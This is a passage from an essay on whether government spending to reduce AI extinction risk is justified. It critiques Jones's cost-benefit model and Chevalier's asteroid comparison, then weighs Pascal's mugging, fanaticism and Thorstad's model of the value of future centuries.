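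Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh quoted the average in the Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

The baseline looks much worse in dollars per person. Jones uses a yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, and his model treats consumption and GDP as the same. Spending the recommended 15.8% for ten years therefore costs each person about $88,000 and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the 30 years of life that an average American would have left after those ten years at $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth about $25,000 per person.

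The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years' income, so life counts for ten times too much relative to the cost. A sign of the problem appears in Jones's own text, where he calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet ten years of spending at 15.8% comes to 158% of one year's GDP.

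With matching units, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns only about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The best amount is also zero in more than three-quarters of the simulated runs. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above roughly 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions were not limited to the next ten years.

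So the 15.8% in the March 2025 draft does not follow from the draft's own assumptions. Jones used the same formula and reported the same results in slides from August 2025. In the abstract of his published chapter, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified under most of the assumptions he considered. That could be true, but only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than in his baseline. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,600 per person. At a value of $7.5 million per person, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.11 percentage points to be justified, or a ninth of a 1% risk. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones called a smaller sum "easy to justify": $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP.

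The model's biggest weakness may be its assumption about how effective spending is. Jones had no data on how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk, so he picked a number and varied it. He also assumed that returns fall off slowly, so that the first billion dollars achieves only slightly more than the hundredth billion. In a field that has had little money, the first few billion could achieve much more than later billions, or could go to research that turns out to be useless. A government considering a budget of a few billion dollars most needs to know which of these would happen, and it can't learn this from the model.

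### What asteroid spending implies about the value of a life

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier asks whether governments spend the way they should under his model. She uses asteroids as the test because, as with AI, an impact could kill everyone and one country's spending also protects the rest.

Chevalier's calculation uses a yearly probability of about 1 in 700,000 for an impact that might cause civilization to collapse, and about 1 in 20,000 for one large enough to destroy a city. The city-destroying impact has a 2% chance of hitting the United States, which covers 2% of Earth's surface. Together these make a yearly risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that planetary defense has halved this risk, which is a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,000 expected deaths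 avoided. She puts the total cost, generously, at $3 billion, so the government paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

She concludes that actual spending on an extinction risk falls far short of what the value of a statistical life would suggest. But the calculation treats a strike on one American city as if it killed every American, and does the same for an impact that might end civilization. It also assumes that spending since 2015 halved the risk from large asteroids, which earlier surveys had already mostly removed. Changing these assumptions one after another greatly changes the result.

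| Assumption, each added to those above it | Implied value of an American life |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's own figures | $0.75 million |
| A strike on a US city kills 1 million people | $1.2 million |
| A "possible collapse" impact kills a quarter of Americans, in line with Posner's share of the world | $5 million |
| Only a tenth of the risk from large asteroids was left in 2015 | $45 million |

Chevalier calls the halving permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting more years would bring the figure back down, and counting everyone on Earth instead of only Americans would divide it by about 24. The calculation therefore can't show whether the United States spends too little on asteroid defense.

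Her explanations for low spending are more convincing, and they apply to AI. People seem to want asteroid defense. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults called it a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. But the public can't easily tell how much should be spent on a very unlikely disaster, and this would be even harder with AI, because experts dispute the probability. Most countries also leave asteroid defense to the United States and Europe. With AI, they could undermine the work as well as leave it to others, because a country that ignored limits on AI development might profit from everyone else's restraint.

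Asteroid defense is very poor value for money if the only benefit counted is a lower risk of human extinction. The researcher Toby Newberry estimated in 2021 that spending $1.2 billion on detecting the largest asteroids would lower that risk by about 1 in 300 billion. The reduction is so small because hardly any of the risk is left. With 8 billion people alive, it would prevent less than a thirtieth of one expected death, at a cost of about $45 billion per life saved.

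Newberry's figure is much less favorable than Chevalier's, mainly because Newberry counts only extinction, while most of the risk Chevalier counts comes from impacts that many people would survive. The asteroid budget is therefore a precedent for spending to avoid rare disasters, but only a weak one for spending to avoid extinction.

### How large a reduction would pay for itself

A simpler test, which uses neither Jones's model nor the asteroid budget, is to divide a program's cost by the value of the lives at risk. This gives the smallest risk reduction that would justify the program. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The last column compares the required reduction with the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which is 0.38%.

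| Total cost | Break-even risk reduction | Share of a 0.38% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 43,000 |
| $3 billion | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 4,300 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 130 |
| $310 billion (1% of US GDP) | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 42 |

These thresholds are low, even though the calculation leaves out benefits to foreigners and future generations and uses a forecast from the less worried group. A $3 billion program would be worth its cost if it removed one part in 4,300 of the risk. Nobody has shown that AI safety work reduces the risk by that much. Engineers could measure how far a spacecraft moved an asteroid. AI researchers can measure whether a method makes a system behave better in a test, but not how much that improvement lowers the probability of extinction. A program could also raise the risk, for example by making dangerous systems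 seem safe enough to release.

A program can pass the test without being the best use of the money. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, pointed out that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $3 billion would save 600,000 people. AI spending would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 13,000 to save as many in expectation, counting all 8 billion people alive. A donor might apply that standard, though governments rarely do when spending on their own citizens' safety.

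Current spending on AI safety is hard to measure because there seems to be no official count, and it is often unclear whether to include work that makes a commercial product more reliable. The same forum post gives a worldwide total of just over $100 million for 2024 but cites no source, so the figure is at best a rough guide. If it is about right, the world spent roughly a third as much on AI safety that year as NASA spent on planetary defense. The total has probably grown since then. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Spending $100 million would break even if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 34 million.

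Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, say that governments should rely on this kind of calculation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now undertake. Longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future, often defend such spending by appealing to the vast number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on that.

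They seem right that the value of present lives can be enough to justify the spending. A $3 billion program breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in a million, so someone who thinks it would lower the risk by one in 10,000 doesn't need to count future generations. Someone who thinks it would lower the risk by only one in a billion would have to appeal to the value of the far future, because counting Americans alive today, or even everyone alive today, wouldn't justify the cost.

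## How to tell whether the case is Pascalian

The comparison with Pascal's wager is strongest when an argument appeals to the far future. So many people might live one day that almost any chance of helping them, however small, can look worth taking. Pascal's argument involves an infinite reward, so a critic can attribute its strange result to the infinity. Philosophers therefore use a version of the problem in which every number is finite.

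### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this arrow notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

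The stranger is almost certainly lying. But an expected-value reasoner could refuse only if the probability that he is telling the truth were about 1 in 3^^^^3 or smaller, and Yudkowsky could find no good reason to make it that small. People normally give complicated stories less credence than simple ones, but this story barely gets more complicated as the threat grows, because a few extra symbols make the number vastly larger. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted he couldn't say what principle justified refusing.

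*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between Pascal and an unarmed mugger. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back many times its contents the next day. Pascal reasonably refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims that he can grant any number of happy days by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

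Pascal would have handed over his wallet even if he had thought the mugger's promise less probable, because the mugger could have raised the offer. Fanaticism is the view that people ought to choose this way. It holds that a chance of gaining some good, however tiny the chance, outweighs any certain good if the possible gain is large enough. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be must accept this view.

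### Why refusing is hard to justify

Most people would refuse the mugger, but a general rule for refusing causes problems in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering further exchanges. Each one multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1% of its previous value. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

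Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three faults. It may be reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, so that anyone following it would accept the final ticket. It may be timid, so that anyone following it would at some point refuse an exchange that hardly changes the risk, no matter how large the prize. Or it may rank one gamble above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

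Timidity has a strange implication, although it sounds like the natural choice. The simplest timid view puts a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra happy years add almost nothing. The good an action does then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could do almost no good because many wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago.

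The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks consequences like this are worse than fanaticism itself. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Like most people, he feels that the donor should save the person, but he distrusts this feeling because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He later defended a version of that argument against newer objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

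Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that people live only once, so nobody can take a long shot often enough for the rare win to make up for the losses. Wilkinson grants that this has some appeal when people are choosing for themselves, but replies that the fate of the world depends on the choices of countless people, some of whose long shots will eventually succeed. This reply is fair for chances of one in a million, but for chances of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ it works only if the universe contains vastly more decision-makers than Earth ever will, which Wilkinson considers plausible.

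A threshold must also work in cases where every outcome is improbable. In an example from Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, a player receives a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some huge number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that a person following Monton's rule would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas describe a revised rule, under which a person ignores only the extreme best and worst ends of the range, but this rule is still timid.

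A more practical problem is that a large risk can be sliced into parts that each fall below the threshold. Lewis's "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" gives a rough estimate of 8 in a million for the risk of injury from crossing a British road without looking. If people could ignore any risk below 1 in 100,000, they would never need to look. Yet someone who crossed that way every day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of injury. The result depends on whether one counts a single crossing or a lifetime of them, and the rule doesn't specify which to count.

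Effective altruists have not settled the matter either. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that there are sometimes good reasons to treat very low probabilities as zero. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, agrees that people shouldn't chase incredibly small chances of enormous value, but he accepts that every theory of choice that gives this answer has other consequences that are just as hard to believe.

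A government doesn't have to wait for the puzzle to be solved, because the puzzle affects the case for AI spending only if that case resembles the mugger's offer. The resemblance depends on how large the risk is, how much the spending would reduce it, and how much of the argument rests on the far future.

### Is the risk itself tiny?

Pascal gave the mugger a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI, 0.38%, is about 40 trillion times higher. Yudkowsky also rejects the comparison, because he considers an AI catastrophe a serious prospect rather than a remote one. He regards the mugging as an example of bad reasoning.

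His rule is that nobody should defend work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by a large impact. If a project has only a minute chance of affecting humanity's future, he thinks some other project will have a larger chance of an equally large effect, and the money should go there. He also objects that people who say the stakes justify action at any probability no longer have to produce evidence or answer objections. This suggests testing an argument about AI by asking the person making it what they would conclude if the risk turned out to be a million times lower. The argument is Pascalian if their conclusion stays the same.

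A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, applies the point to ordinary probabilities. People in AI safety told its author that the chance of human extinction within ten years was 10%, 20% or even 99%. The author's own guess was closer to 1%, which is roughly the share of people who have celiac disease, and people often reason about chances of that size.

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, argues that acting on even a one-in-a-million chance is ordinary prudence. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practice for engine failure, and nobody considers them gullible for doing so. In an election with more than 10 million voters, one vote usually has less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, but many people consider voting worthwhile.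 Asteroid defense also continues, although Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. He would call a chance of one in 10 billion Pascalian and one in 100 clearly not, but he leaves the exact boundary open.

His examples are not equally strong. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million risk per flight would mean dozens of crashes every year, and voters together are certain to produce a result. The asteroid is the only example that may never happen in the whole history of civilization. That makes it the most like an unprecedented AI disaster, but it is also the example where current spending has the least to do with extinction. The size of the sacrifice also matters. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices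 for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

The strongest outside critics deny that anyone has shown the risk to be large. In a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say that a UFO is coming and have an answer to every objection. In his view, a sensible person wouldn't try to refute them point by point, because their robes and way of life are enough to suggest a cult. He thought belief in superintelligence deserved the same treatment, because it offers clever people a story in which they save the world and distracts them from the harm that computers already do.

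Judging a movement from outside is quick and usually right, since most prophecies of doom are false. But it can't distinguish a false alarm from a true one that also attracts odd people. The argument was also stronger in 2016, when the case for worrying about AI rested almost entirely on abstract reasoning. People can now examine AI systems that have improved faster than forecasters expected. Their progress makes very powerful AI more plausible, but it doesn't show whether such AI would escape human control.

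Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of AI forecasts, call the published probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that if governments accepted even a 1% risk to billions of lives, they would have to consider drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. This is a good reason to demand evidence for the 1%, but it is a different objection from the one about Pascal's mugger, because Pascal would have lost his wallet even if his estimate had been sound.

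### Is the risk reduction tiny?

In April 2026 Elliott Thornley argued that a case can be a Pascal's mugging even when the risk is large. Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time, and will send all of humanity to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but handing over your wallet would be foolish because it would almost certainly make no difference. In the same way, people who say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone still need to show that spending money to prevent it would lower that chance.

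Thornley believes that individuals can make enough of a difference. He says the outcome is still undecided, and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of the presidents and company heads whose decisions will matter. This argument is weak. It shows that a person's chance of helping is better than the stranger's, but nearly anything has a better chance than the stranger's. Being connected to a president through a few acquaintances also falls far short of being able to change what the president does.

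A commenter raised the harder problem that efforts to prevent a disaster may also cause one. People who work on AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects make things worse. The relevant figure is the chance of preventing a disaster minus the chance of causing one, which could be negative for some projects.

The figure also depends on who is paying. Suppose a $3 billion government program would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. A donor who gives $3,000 to the same work pays for a millionth of it, and a proportional share of the effect is 1 in 10 billion, which Lewis would call Pascalian. But a million such donors could fund the entire program, so if the program is prudent, it would be odd to call each gift foolish. The donor gets the same value for money as the government. With 8 billion people alive, the $3,000 saves 0.8 lives in expectation.

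Yudkowsky proposes judging the effort as a whole. He says any large project that either succeeds or fails will have a tiny effect per dollar, and that alone doesn't make it Pascalian. It would be Pascalian if the whole project had only a tiny chance of success. This seems a better standard than the effect of one person's gift, because it doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the cost. It also correctly classes the mugging as Pascalian, since a million people who handed over their wallets would almost certainly get nothing back.

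By this standard, a program that lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 is not Pascalian. The weak point is the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which nobody can check. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can still reasonably call the spending Pascalian if they think all the AI safety research governments could ever buy would lower the risk by only one in a trillion.

Monton's threshold would not help that person. Tarsney (2023) observes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that in real decisions about existential risk, as in elections, the important outcomes usually have middling probabilities whatever anyone does. If a program lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, both extinction and survival remain far too likely to ignore, and only the difference is small. Tarsney thinks that giving up a large, certain good for such a minute difference feels just as fanatical as paying the mugger. But he proves that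 any theory forbidding every such trade must violate principles that are very hard to deny. He suggests that reason may require neither fanaticism nor its opposite.

### Does the case need astronomical stakes?

One reader replied that the forum post comparing AI risk with celiac disease had missed the point, because the small probability in the argument is the probability that humanity will have septillions of descendants. In the best-known calculation of this kind, Bostrom estimated that a civilization spread among the stars could support at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10³⁰ lives, far more than anyone could save by other means.

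Narayanan and Kapoor have this reasoning in mind when they bring up Pascal's wager. They write that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents every future life, it follows that "x-risk should be everyone's top priority all the time". This is a good objection to anyone who relies on numbers like Bostrom's. It doesn't apply to a program whose benefits to people alive today justify its cost, which is the test Shulman and Thornley want governments to use.

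The reader also remarked that a high risk of extinction makes a vast future less likely. The philosopher David Thorstad works this out mathematically in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

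With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures the value of this century, v, and the expected value of everything afterward, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The benefit is therefore

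(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

The benefit of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving to a future worth five centuries. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but the future is then worth 50 centuries, so the benefit in both cases is a tenth of a century. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less the higher the risk is, because the future being saved is worth less.

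In this model, the benefit can't exceed the value of one century, so the prospect of 10⁵² future lives can't justify spending. But the benefit can still be large. A $3 billion program would break even if it removed one part in 4,300 of the risk, and a reduction of that size is worth about eight and a half days of all humanity's existence. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

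In the model, reducing risk can be worth much more if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as this century, and cutting a 0.02% risk by a tenth is worth about five million times as much. So growth makes the benefit astronomical only if the risk is low, and most people worried about AI think the risk is high.

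They usually reply that the risk won't stay high. Humanity may be in a dangerous period between gaining the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If so, surviving this century could lead to a very long future. Thorstad assumed a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes, and calculated the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterward | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
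|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The benefit is very large only if the risk soon becomes extremely low and stays that way for a very long time. Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting this. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety. In the main economic model behind that idea, the danger comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI comes from new technology. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but an AI able to take over Earth could probably also defeat a colony on Mars.

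The most important reason here is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, which Thorstad leaves out as too complicated for one paper. Some people who fear AI also think that, if humans can keep it under control, it could manage every other risk for as long as civilization lasts. If they are right, the far future could depend heavily on what happens with AI this century. But their argument requires a second forecast, about what a controlled superintelligence would do for thousands of years, and there is even less evidence for that than there is about extinction.
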